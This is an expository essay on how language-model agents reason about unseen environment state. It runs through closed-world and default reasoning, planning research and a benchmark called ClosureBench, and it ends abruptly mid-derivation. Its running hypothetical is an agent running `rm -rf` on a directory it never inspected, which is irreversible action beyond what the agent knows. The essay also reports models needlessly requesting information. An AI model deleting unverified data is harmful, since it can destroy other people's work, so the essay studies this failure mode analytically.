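# Closed-world assumptions in language-model agents' reasoning about unobserved environment state

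## Closed-world, open-world and default reasoning about what an agent cannot see

Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if it has not been given and does not follow from what has. Under the open-world assumption, the same statement counts as unknown. Both rules come from work on logic and databases in the 1970s. They matter for language-model agents, which run commands on real computers, because these agents constantly act on files, servers and databases they have mostly not seen. An agent that deletes a directory without opening it has in effect assumed what the directory contains.

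### The agent loop and partial observation

An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop. It issues a command or tool call, reads the result and decides the next step. A program around the model, called the scaffold, runs the commands, returns their results and manages the text the model works from. An observation is whatever a command returns. The environment state is everything true of the files, machines, accounts and people that an action can affect, whether or not the agent has observed it.

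Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent runs a command that reports the disk 97 percent full. It then lists the top-level directory, and the scaffold returns a list of names that includes `tmp_export`. The model could next output a command to delete `tmp_export` and its contents. At this point the agent has seen only the name. It doesn't know what files are inside (if there are any), who put them there, whether a program reads them every night, or whether a copy exists elsewhere.

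This is partial observation, and it has several causes. Often the agent never ran the command that would have shown the fact. Sometimes it ran a command that leaves things out. A plain directory listing on a Unix system omits files whose names begin with a dot, and an account without the right permissions cannot look inside some directories. An observation may also have been correct when the agent made it, but a colleague has since copied something in. The output rarely marks these gaps, and a list of directory names looks the same whether the directories are empty or full.

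### Two readings of a missing fact

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter formally defined the two assumptions in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). His example is an airline's database, which lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse infers that the flight does not connect them, even though the database contains no such statement.

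To make this exact, let DB be the stored facts and rules, and let P(c) stand for any elementary positive statement, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse". Under the open-world assumption, the answers to a query are whatever one can prove from DB. Under the closed-world assumption, they are whatever one can prove from the larger set

$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

which is DB together with the negation of every elementary statement that DB does not prove.

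A second example from Reiter shows how much closed-world and open-world answers can differ. A school has four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is nobody, because no teacher can be proved not to teach B from the stored facts. To get the ordinary answer in an open world, the school would also have to store its negative facts, of which there are eight, compared with four positive ones. The ratio is far higher in a realistic database, so it is more practical to store only the positive facts and treat the rest as false.

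Programs usually implement the closed-world assumption through negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program tries to prove it and fails. Prolog handles "not" this way, as Reiter points out. The assumption itself is a claim that everything true is in the record or follows from it. Negation as failure is a procedure, and the reliability of its result depends on whether that claim holds and how thorough the search is. An agent that searches one log file for `tmp_export` and finds nothing has not shown that the facts available to it imply no use of the directory.

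In the running example, the agent's observations neither state nor imply that `tmp_export` contains files, that anyone other than the requesting user relies on it, or that a backup of it exists. Under closed-world reasoning, the agent treats all three claims as false and concludes that the directory is empty, nobody else uses it, and there is no backup. Under open-world reasoning, it treats all three as unknown, so it does not yet have grounds to delete the directory or to leave it alone.

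The third "no" is the cautious answer, because an agent that believed there was no backup would have a reason to hold back. Closed-world reasoning denies whatever positive statement is missing, so whether it encourages a deletion depends on which statements someone phrased positively. Hazards on a computer are mostly phrased positively (there *is* another user, there *is* a job that reads this), so in practice missing information tends to favour going ahead.

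Reiter states explicitly that the closed-world reading presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the keeper of the school's records did not know whether a teaches C, the blank would be read as "no" when it should be read as "don't know". The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, illustrates the same condition with a house's wiring. A user tells a diagnostic system which switches are up and which circuit breakers are broken, and the system takes every other switch to be down and every other breaker to be fine. This works because the user knows how the system will interpret an omission and reports accordingly. The people who use `tmp_export` have no such agreement with the agent on the server to make their use visible in a directory listing.

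There is a logical cost as well. Suppose the agent has read a note that last night's export went either to `tmp_export` or to `old_export`. It can prove neither half of the "either ... or", so the closed-world rule adds the negation of both, and the enlarged set contradicts the note. Reiter gives this case in abstract form and proves that it cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, in which every rule or fact asserts at most one positive statement. He also proves that closed-world answers are always definite: "one of these two, I can't tell which" is never among them. That is harmless for a timetable. For an agent halfway through an investigation it removes the very answer it most often needs. (A milder version, the local closed-world assumption, reads silence as "no" only for the predicates or places that someone has declared complete.)

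### Filling a gap with what is typical

An agent uses default reasoning when it gives an unseen fact its typical value, such as assuming that a database is a test database without evidence either way. If it assumes that a server has no other users because none appeared, it is using closed-world reasoning, which takes something to be false because nothing showed it to be true. People often conflate the two, which is understandable, since Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, lists the closed-world assumption as one of a family of defaults, all of the pattern "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". But they can be separated, and Etherington, in *Reasoning with incomplete information*, distinguishes default or prototypical reasoning from closed-world reasoning.

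Default reasoning might assume that `tmp_export` contains files, since people rarely make a directory and leave it empty; that nobody else relies on them, since temporary files are usually one program's leftovers; and that there is a backup, since organisations usually back up their servers. The first and third assumptions contradict the closed-world answers. An agent that deletes the directory because "it's empty" and one that deletes it because "it's only scratch data, and backed up anyway" issue the same command after different mistakes, and different observations would have corrected them.

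The two inferences also need different justifications. A closed-world conclusion is sound if the record is complete. A default can rest on an incomplete record, but it requires a regularity in the world and no sign that the present case is an exception. In one of Reiter's examples, a travel-planning system assumes that a person's home town is Palo Alto unless it can determine otherwise. Reiter adds that a missing entry for John Doe's home town isn't enough for the default to apply. If the database holds a rule that people live where their employer is, and also holds the employer's location, the system can derive the home town and must not use the default. Likewise, if the agent opened a configuration file ten steps ago that names `tmp_export` as the input of a billing job, it can infer that the directory is important, even though nothing it read explicitly described the directory that way.

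Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, turned the pattern into a formal system, default logic. A default theory has two parts, a set W of hard facts and a set D of default rules. A rule for the running example would be

$$\frac{\text{NamedTmp}(x) \;:\; M\,\text{Disposable}(x)}{\text{Disposable}(x)}$$

where M means "it is consistent with everything believed that". In words: if x has "tmp" in its name, and nothing believed rules out that x is disposable, then one may believe that x is disposable. Adding a fact can take the conclusion away again, which never happens in ordinary logic, where new premises leave old proofs standing. Logicians call this property non-monotonicity.

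A rule like this is hard to apply to the directory's name because its two halves suggest opposite conclusions. Things named tmp are typically disposable, but exports are typically data that somebody asked for. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) discuss this kind of conflict using the example of a man who is both a Quaker (typically a pacifist) and a Republican (typically not one). With the rules in their simplest form, default logic yields two conflicting sets of beliefs and accepts either. Reiter and Criscuolo think the sensible result is no belief on the matter, and they get it by rewriting each rule so that it does not apply to anything known to fall under the other. That seems right for `tmp_export` too, because the name alone supports no conclusion, and an agent that drew one would be giving one half of the name more weight than the other.

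They also distinguish two senses of "most". "Most birds fly" describes a normal bird, so one assumes that Polly, a bird, flies. "Most voters prefer Carter" reports a majority, and nobody would assume from it that a particular voter prefers him. Default logic covers only the first sense. The claim that "most databases an agent is handed are test databases" seems closer to the second, because a live database is not an abnormal test database in the way that a flightless bird is an abnormal bird.

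Language-model agents reason in both ways without stating a rule. No line of code in the scaffold contains the closed-world assumption, and the model has no list of defaults that an engineer could inspect and correct. Reiter similarly observed that many language-understanding programs of the 1970s had their defaults built into the reasoning code rather than in the knowledge it reasoned from. McCarthy's *Circumscription* argued that it is often useful to analyse a program by ascribing beliefs to it, even if it manipulates no sentences in a formal language. On this view, an agent that writes "leftover temporary files, safe to remove" has stated its default. If it deletes the files without mentioning other users, it acts as if it believed there were none, though it may never have represented the question. The closed-world habit is then harder to catch because the agent has often written nothing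 that a reader could dispute.

### Why an agent cannot do without such assumptions

Two old problems in artificial intelligence show why agents can't rely only on open-world reasoning and checking whatever they don't know.

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a box does not move it, but a program that reasons in standard logic needs a separate axiom for each such non-effect. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, that could mean close to 10,000 axioms. Reiter describes a default that replaces them, under which every action leaves every relation unchanged unless one can deduce otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved, while philosophers have moved on to a broader one about how a reasoner limits what it must reconsider after acting. An agent on a server relies on the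 frame default at every step because it cannot re-read the whole disk after each command. The default is reasonable for the agent's own commands, but it does not rule out a colleague filling `tmp_export` while the agent is busy elsewhere. To rule that out, one must also assume that nobody else has acted, which is a closed-world assumption about events.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything an action needs in order to succeed. In McCarthy's example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition. He also imagines giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which the group must cross a river in a boat for two, to a man who proposes walking to a bridge. Told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the man replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". When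 he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. He is reasoning under an open-world assumption, which leaves open whatever the puzzle doesn't rule out, so he can't conclude that the boat will get anyone across. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is to conjecture that the only things preventing the boat's use are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

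Deleting a directory also has a list of this kind. `tmp_export` might contain another disk's mount point, a running program might have files open in it, a second server might read it over the network, or a lawyer might have asked for it to be preserved. An agent can check each of these, but the list has no end, and each check returns another partial observation that the agent may again presume is complete, such as a directory listing that omits dot-files.

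An agent could instead use probabilities, keeping a belief state, which is a distribution over the possible states of the unseen server. McCarthy considered this idea and thought probabilities came too late in the process. People settle on the normal interpretation, with no bridge or monster, before they consider the odd possibilities, and they usually never set up the space of cases to which probabilities would be assigned. This is a good objection to probability as a complete substitute, but it is weaker once the agent has thought of a possibility such as "somebody else may be using this", because it can then ask how likely that is and how bad it would be to be wrong.

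So some assumptions are unavoidable, and Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, defend making them as the best anyone can do with incomplete information. Their defence fits a reasoner that can revise its conclusions. Reiter's travel consultant, having planned a trip from Palo Alto, learns that the traveller starts from Los Angeles and replans the first leg. After deleting the files in `tmp_export`, the agent can withdraw its belief just as easily, but the files stay deleted. McCarthy noted in passing that a program that has made a plan using circumscription might carry it out at once or might first look for further facts that would change it. He called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life, and on a server with other people's work on it, it is a rule of conjecture.

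The agent therefore has to judge which assumptions are warranted. On the server, it can reasonably assume that listing a directory will not alter the directory, and it need not investigate far-fetched hazards. It has less reason to assume that `tmp_export` holds nothing anyone wants. That assumption rests only on the `tmp` in the name, the agent could test much of it with a single read-only command, and if it is false, the deletion may be impossible to undo.

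## When a missing fact may be read as false: planning programs and language models

Long before language models, people who wrote planning programs had to decide how a program should treat a fact it had not been given. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the initial state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) defines classical planning, the basic case, as planning in which every action has one predictable result and the description of the initial state is complete.

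Their example is a suitcase with two latches, each of which needs its own key. The initial state consists of five facts: the first latch is up, the second is down, the suitcase is locked, the planner holds the second key, and it does not hold the first. With so few facts, writing out the negative ones is easy. Doing so for something the size of a file system is impractical, so classical planners, like Reiter's databases, have traditionally relied on the closed-world assumption.

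Reading a missing fact as false suits a planner whose description comes from someone who knows the whole state. When a program has to collect its own description one command at a time, a fact missing from that description may still be true.

### A software agent that recorded where its knowledge was complete

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a program in nearly the same position as today's agents. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes it as a software robot, or softbot, that worked through a UNIX shell and the Web. It sent mail, transferred files and ran file commands, and it gathered information from early internet search services. Its planner, XII, alternated between planning and running commands.

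Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption suited a planner with incomplete information. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, explain the difficulty with a goal such as "make all files in /tex write-protected". Under the closed-world assumption, the planner would protect the files it knew about and wrongly conclude that it had finished. Under the open-world assumption, it could never conclude that it had finished, because there might always be another file. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, later called the closed-world assumption "no longer valid" for such agents and wrote that the open-world assumption "leads to paralysis".

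The softbot's designers solved this problem by noticing that some commands return everything of a certain kind. The UNIX command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory, including those whose names begin with a dot. If the softbot runs it on `/tex` and gets back `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`, it learns that the directory contains these two files and no others. Golden and colleagues stress that the softbot is not assuming this, because the command's output establishes it.

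The softbot cannot store "no other files here" as a list of absent files, so it keeps two databases. The first, $D_M$, holds ordinary facts, each marked true or false. The second, $D_C$, holds completeness statements, which are claims about the first database. A completeness statement has the form LCW(Φ), for "local closed world", where Φ is a pattern with variables in it, and it means:

$$\text{for every substitution } \theta, \text{ if } \Phi\theta \text{ is true in the world, then } \Phi\theta \in D_M$$

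After the listing, the softbot adds LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex)) to the second database. The formula means that every file *f* whose parent directory is `/tex` appears among the stored facts.

To look up a fact, the softbot first searches $D_M$ and returns the stored truth value if the fact is there. Otherwise, it checks whether $D_C$ implies completeness for facts of that kind, and answers "false" if it does and "unknown" if it doesn't. Shaked and Weld give the example of a file named `core`. After the softbot lists the root directory, $D_M$ contains neither "core is in root" nor its negation, but $D_C$ contains a completeness statement covering every file in root, so the softbot infers that `core` is not there.

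The same procedure determines what an agent may conclude about `tmp_export`. If the agent runs `ls -a` on the directory and sees only two log files, it may conclude that `payroll.csv` is not there. If the listing also included a subdirectory, the agent could not conclude anything about the files inside it, because the completeness statement covers only files directly under `tmp_export`. The agent also cannot conclude anything from the listing about who reads the log files, because no directory listing is complete for that kind of fact.

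The softbot can also combine completeness statements. If it has a complete list of the files Smith owns and a complete list of the files in `/tex`, it can list Smith's files in `/tex` without running another command. It can't do this if it has only the complete list for the directory and no record of who owns the files.

All of this depends on an accurate description of each command. In Golden and colleagues' version, the description of `ls -a` includes the condition that the directory be readable, and XII automatically derives the completeness statements from the description. Shaked and Weld use a simplified `ls` that yields the same completeness statement without `-a`. This simplification is harmless in a paper about search, but real `ls` skips dot-files, so a program using this description would conclude that a directory containing only a `.env` file (where developers often keep passwords)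 was empty.

Commands that only observe can add completeness, whereas commands that change the machine can add or destroy it. If the softbot deletes every file in `/tex`, it knows the directory's whole contents, even if it didn't before. If it has recorded the length of every file in `/papers` and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, so it must withdraw the statement that its record of lengths is complete. Moving a new file into `/papers` can have the same effect, because the softbot may not know the new file's length. Moving a file out leaves the record complete. When a planned step would destroy completeness that a later step needs, XII can reorder the steps or add a command to recover the missing fact, such as one that measures the new file's length.

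These rules cover the softbot's own actions. Golden and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the machine, or at least that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. They knew this was an idealisation, and the actual softbot gave its beliefs expiry times. An agent on a shared server would need something similar.

Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on file-handling problems with and without the completeness statements. On a set of 22 problems, 13 of them solvable, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 724 without, and total computing time rose from 109 to 966 seconds. The true gap is larger, because without the statements the softbot failed to finish eight of the problems within the 100-second limit for each. On a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without. In a typical file search without them, the softbot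 ran 16 redundant directory listings. In *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, Etzioni, Golden and Weld (1997) reported an overall hundredfold reduction in actions executed.

So the open-world version of the softbot mostly wasted effort requesting information it already had. Etzioni and colleagues describe their inference method as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never wrongly concludes "false" if its stored information is correct, but occasionally leaves a fact unknown that it could have settled. They report that it makes over 99 percent of the desired inferences, so these omissions did little harm.

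### Planning around what remains unknown

Even a planner with accurate completeness statements has to deal with facts that stay unknown. One approach, which *Answer Set Planning* and other work call conformant planning, is to find a plan that works whatever those facts turn out to be. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines this as finding a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach the goal from all possible initial states and for all uncertain effects.

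The planner keeps track of the set of states that might be the real one, which is a simple kind of belief state. In the notation of *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019), let *b* be that set and let *F(a, s)* be the states that action *a* may lead to from state *s*. After the action, the set becomes

$$b_a = \bigcup_{s \in b} F(a, s)$$

and a plan succeeds if every state left at the end is a goal state. An action is allowed only if its preconditions hold in every state in *b*. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* gives the example of starting to repair an electrical device without being sure that the power is off. Deletion is similar. If "nobody needs these files" is a precondition, the planner can't use the delete command while even one state in the set includes someone who needs them.

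The other approach, contingent (or conditional) planning, is to observe first and let the plan branch on the result. It adds a sensor model, a function that gives the observation an action would produce in each state. After each observation, the planner discards the states that would have produced a different one. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* points out that some problems have a conditional plan but no conformant one. For example, an agent may need a server's maintenance mode on without knowing whether it is already on, and have a command that toggles it. No fixed sequence of toggles is sure to leave the mode on, but checking the status and toggling only if the mode is off always works.

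For `tmp_export`, a roughly conformant plan would be to copy the directory to a second disk with plenty of room and then delete the original. The data survives whether it was disposable or contained billing records. But if a nightly job reads the files from the old path, the job fails, so the plan does not work in every possible state. A contingent plan would list the files, look for programs that have them open, search the scheduled jobs for the directory's name, and delete the directory only if these checks find no sign that it is needed.

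A complete contingent plan, covering all future observations, can be prohibitively large, as *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) notes. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts allow over a million possible initial states, and a real server has far more than 20 such facts. Golden and colleagues thought exhaustive planning appropriate in critical domains with irreversible actions, but found the exponential growth in planning time daunting. Shaked and Weld ruled out even listing the possible states of something as complex as a file system. XII therefore planned a little, took an action, looked at the result and planned again, as most language-model agents do now.

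The weakness of that compromise is that an early step may ruin the later ones. Golden and colleagues compare it to the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors and can't find out what is behind either without opening it. They give `rm`, the UNIX delete command, as an example of an irreversible action that can make a solvable goal unsolvable. The comparison doesn't quite fit an agent deciding whether to delete a directory, because the agent can usually check what is inside first.

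In some current systems, a language model translates the task into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and one of these older, classical planners finds the plan. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that such systems inherit PDDL's closed-world assumption, which makes uncertain beliefs hard to represent. They compared conservative methods, which plan only from given or observed facts, with aggressive methods, which fill in every missing fact and plan all the way to the goal. In one test domain of 100 problems, an agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without being told which rooms connect.

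Across three language models, both strategies solved similar shares of the problems. Conservative methods usually had far fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model. Aggressive methods made about 40 percent fewer calls when they had accurate statistics about the layout (such as one room being west of another 83 percent of the time). Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed much more often. Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics nearly as facts, which is the default reasoning described earlier without the allowance for exceptions. The researchers did not test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

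Aggressive planning is workable in their simulator because a wrong guess about a door produces an error message, and the agent replans. But if an agent wrongly guesses that `tmp_export` is disposable, the delete command succeeds, and no error prompts it to replan.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, have a household robot mark such guesses as guesses. A language model proposes, say, that there may be a plate in the fridge, and the planner records this as "unknown" and inserts a step to check it before anything depends on it. To keep the plan small, they leave out the branch in which the check fails and replan if that happens. The plan stays optimistic, but the check comes before the action that relies on it. (A guess for which the model supplies no check condition counts as true, which leaves a gap.)

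### ClosureBench: giving language models the rule

None of these experiments shows whether a language model can apply the different rules for missing facts when told which rule applies. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this with 320 scenarios in eight domains, including cloud deployment, hospital access and finance controls. It poses each scenario under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, for a total of 960 instances. The three versions of a scenario have the same facts, inference rules and question, and differ only in the instruction about missing facts.

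A program computes the correct answer to each instance. Let *F*⁺ be the stated positive facts, *F*⁻ the stated negative facts, *R* the rules, and *P(e)* the statement in question, which applies a predicate *P* to some entity *e*. The program goes through these steps in order:

1. It applies the rules to *F*⁺ until nothing new follows. If *P(e)* is among the results, the answer is "true".
2. Otherwise, if *P(e)* is in *F*⁻, the answer is "false".
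3. Otherwise the statement is missing, and the instruction decides. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the local closed-world assumption it is "false" if *P* is on a list of complete predicates and "unknown" if it is not.

In one scenario, the record shows that Service F passed its unit tests but has no entry on whether it has deployment approval. A rule permits a service to deploy to production if it passed unit tests and has deployment approval. Whether Service F may deploy is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. The answer is also "false" in the local version, because the list of complete predicates contains "has deployment approval" and "may deploy".

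The second entry in that list is decisive because the rule gives one sufficient condition for deployment and doesn't rule out others. If only the approval records were complete, the agent could conclude that Service F has no approval but would still have to answer "unknown" about whether it may deploy. Each prompt includes a reminder that a missing fact is false if its predicate is complete, even without an explicit denial, so models don't have to work out how completeness operates.

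In 128 of the scenarios, the answer is the same under all three rules because the record states or implies it. The other 192 are the real test, and Belardinelli and colleagues count one of these as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. This matters because a program that ignored the instruction and always answered "unknown" to missing facts would score 70 percent on the 960 instances and zero on the stricter measure. (They also report a second fixed baseline with 90 percent overall and zero on the stricter measure. That can't be right on their own definitions, since missing one version of each of the 192 scenarios caps the overall score at 80 percent.)

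They tested six models, with three runs each. The table gives average percentages. The two middle columns cover only missing facts under the local rule, and the last column comes from an extension called Ask/Act.

| Model | All 960 instances correct | Scenarios correct under all three rules (192) | Complete predicate: correctly "false" | Incomplete predicate: correctly "unknown" | Needless requests for information |
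|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 | 45.60 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 | 39.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 | 21.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 | 21.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 | 23.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy ranges from 71.18 to 99.86 percent overall, but from 18.23 to 99.31 percent on the scenarios whose answer depends on the rule. Mistral Medium has the second-best overall score but gets only 57 percent of the complete-predicate cases right.

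The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium always answered "unknown" when the predicate was incomplete. Their mistakes under the local rule were all on complete predicates, where they typically answered "unknown" although the prompt gave them enough to answer "false". Llama 4 Scout made this mistake almost every time, but it also got nearly half of the incomplete-predicate cases wrong. Mistral Small did about equally badly on both kinds of predicate, so there is little evidence that it applied the local rule at all.

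Ask/Act turns the answers into decisions. The model should approve if the statement is true, deny if it is false, and request information if it is unknown. Every model except Maverick requested information needlessly in more than a fifth of the cases where the record already supported a denial, and Scout did so in 45.60 percent of them. Like the softbot without completeness statements, these models sought facts that were already settled.

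Two further extensions test whether a model can track where the record is complete. SourceScope has 360 instances and splits the evidence between a source that is complete for certain predicates and one that is partial. The model has to give the answer, choose the right source and classify the absence correctly. Models got all three right in between 61.76 percent (Mistral Small) and 95.37 percent (Maverick) of instances.

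ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn dialogues. In the first turn no predicate is complete, in the second all are, and in the third only a smaller set is. The smaller set still covers the question in half the dialogues, so the answer should stay "false", but in the other half it does not, and the answer should go back to "unknown". The next table gives error rates for both extensions.

| Model | Complete source: absence left open | Partial source: absence read as false | Dialogue: valid "false" dropped for "unknown" |
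|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.07 | 2.73 | 97.33 |
| Mistral Small | 77.04 | 8.48 | 78.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.72 | 29.70 | 18.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.47 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28.62 | 0.00 | 33.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models almost always changed an answer when they had to. They made mistakes when the list of complete predicates shrank but still covered the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. Scout got exactly half the dialogues fully right, the score a model would get by going back to "unknown" whenever the list shrinks. The softbot's designers handled a related problem by writing explicit rules for which completeness statements remain true after a given change. A language model has to judge this from the text of the conversation, and several of these models seem to have treated any shortening of the list as if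 no predicate were complete any more.

DeepSeek Flash differed from the other models. In the base test, it never treated a fact missing from an incomplete predicate as false, but when given two sources, it treated absence from the partial one as false in 29.70 percent of cases. A model that leans towards "unknown" in one format may therefore not do so in another. The two-source format is closer to an agent's work, where one command's output may be exhaustive and the next one's only a sample.

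On the whole, though, these models erred towards "unknown" when they were given the rule. An agent that deletes a directory it never opened makes the opposite mistake. The most likely explanation is that each ClosureBench prompt names one missing fact and offers "unknown" as one of three permitted answers, whereas nobody asks an agent with a full disk whether another user depends on `tmp_export`. If so, a model could do well at ClosureBench and still delete the directory, because it would never consider the missing fact.

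The results also don't show that the models are cautious in general. Answering "false" is safe in the deployment example, where having no approval on record prevents deployment, but dangerous on the server, where it means that nobody else uses the files. Ask/Act can't separate caution about an action from reluctance to answer "false", because it converts answers to decisions mechanically. For example, the published data lists "approve" as the correct action even for the true statement that a service needs a review.

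Belardinelli and colleagues also acknowledge that they generated the text from templates and did not test natural paraphrases or have the models run tools. They therefore present the extensions as controlled experiments that cannot replace tests of deployed agents. The sample is narrow too, with six model configurations from three developers and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best and worst performers, Maverick and Scout, are both Llama 4 models, and general capability doesn't obviously explain the spread in scores. Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the task is neither ambiguous nor especially hard. Randomness in the models' output also affects the scores. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, DeepSeek Pro's score on the 192 scenarios fell from 77.43 to 61.11 percent, while its overall accuracy fell by only three points.

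ClosureBench differs most from real agent work in that it supplies the list of complete predicates. The softbot had such information too, because its programmers had described each command by hand. A language-model agent usually has to judge whether a command's output is complete. A search tool, for example, may stop after a fixed number of results.

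## What a command takes for granted, and how a language model supplies it

Outside a test like ClosureBench, nobody points out the fact an agent is missing. The agent's commands still depend on facts it may not have considered. A presupposition of a command is a fact about the environment that must hold for the command to do what the agent intends and nothing else.

### What deleting `tmp_export` presupposes

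Suppose the agent with the full disk runs `rm -rf tmp_export`. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, `rm` with these two options removes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation (The Open Group, 2024). The table lists facts that must hold for the command to free disk space without doing harm.

| Presupposition | What the agent sees if it is false |
|---|---|
| `tmp_export` exists in the current directory | No message, because `-f` suppresses the error for a missing path |
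| The agent's account may delete it | An error message |
| No program has its files open | No message, but the space stays occupied until the program closes them |
| Nobody needs the files, or another copy exists | No message |
| No scheduled job will look for the directory | No message to the agent, but the job may fail later |

The third row follows from the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*. Deleting a file removes its name, but if a program still has the file open, the file itself remains until the program closes it. If the agent deletes a log that a running program is writing to, nobody can find the log by name any more, but the disk stays as full as before.

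Of the five, only missing permission produces an error. In the other cases `rm` prints nothing, just as it does when the command works as intended.

Programmers have long described commands by their preconditions, which must hold before the command runs, and their postconditions, which hold afterwards. *Caruca* (2025), which presents a system for deriving such descriptions automatically, gives plain `rm` as an example: it succeeds if its argument is an ordinary file and fails if the argument is a directory or doesn't exist. A bug-finding tool called Shseer uses similar descriptions to detect scripts that might accidentally delete a system directory. But these preconditions concern whether the command will run and what it will do to the file system. Whether anyone needs the files is partly a fact about people, so even a complete description of `rm` can't provide it.

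Some commands check a presupposition before acting. `rmdir tmp_export` deletes the directory only if it is empty and otherwise fails with an error. An agent that believes the directory is empty therefore has no reason to prefer `rm -rf`, which has the same effect if the agent is right and deletes the directory's contents if it is wrong. Confirmation prompts offer limited protection. By default, `rm` asks only before deleting write-protected items, and only when its input comes from a terminal, which a scaffold may not provide.

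### From many possible states to one command

A language model produces a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The program running the model draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not require the model to determine what `tmp_export` contains before producing a command to delete it.

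One way to analyse this is to treat the next-token distribution as an average over hidden facts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model implicitly infers a hidden "concept" behind the text it is continuing, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes out the corresponding sum. In those papers, the hidden variable is something like a style or a task. If we let it be the state *s* of the server instead, the sum becomes

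$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s p(s \mid \text{history}) \; p(\text{next} \mid \text{history}, s)$$

The first factor is the probability of state *s* given the text so far, which reflects the model's training data. The second is the probability of the next token given the same text and a writer who was dealing with state *s*.

Suppose the history makes it 90 percent likely that a directory like `tmp_export` is disposable and 10 percent likely that it is in use. For simplicity, suppose also that a writer who knew it was disposable would delete it, and one who knew it was in use would leave it alone. The average is then a 90 percent probability of deleting the directory and a 10 percent probability of leaving it alone. The agent has to do one or the other, and each action suits only one of the two states.

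Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, the agent treats the directory as disposable every time. Across 100 such servers, it deletes all 100 directories, including the 10 in use. If the program instead draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the agent deletes about 90. This is hardly safer, because the draw doesn't depend on what is in the directory. The agent still deletes about 9 of the 10 directories in use and keeps about 9 disposable ones.

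Wagner and Abend (2025) make the same point about a biased coin in *Express Your Doubts*. Always naming the likelier side gives the most correct predictions, and mixing answers in the coin's own proportions is less accurate. They add that the later stages of training reward good individual responses, and a model maximises this reward by putting all the probability on the best response. In practice developers add a penalty that limits this, but a trained model may still act almost greedily even when the program samples from it.

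Greedy decoding also has no separate step for weighing the stakes. If losing the files would be catastrophic, that affects the choice of command only to the extent that it has already lowered the probability of the delete command.

The larger problem is that the average doesn't include checking. Listing the directory first is the best move only for someone who doesn't know whether it is disposable or in use, and everyone in this example already knows.

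Researchers on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying a teacher, call this kind of mismatch the imitation gap. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student who sees less than the teacher learns an average of the teacher's actions. If *f(S)* is what the student observes in state *S*, then on observing *o* the student learns

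$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

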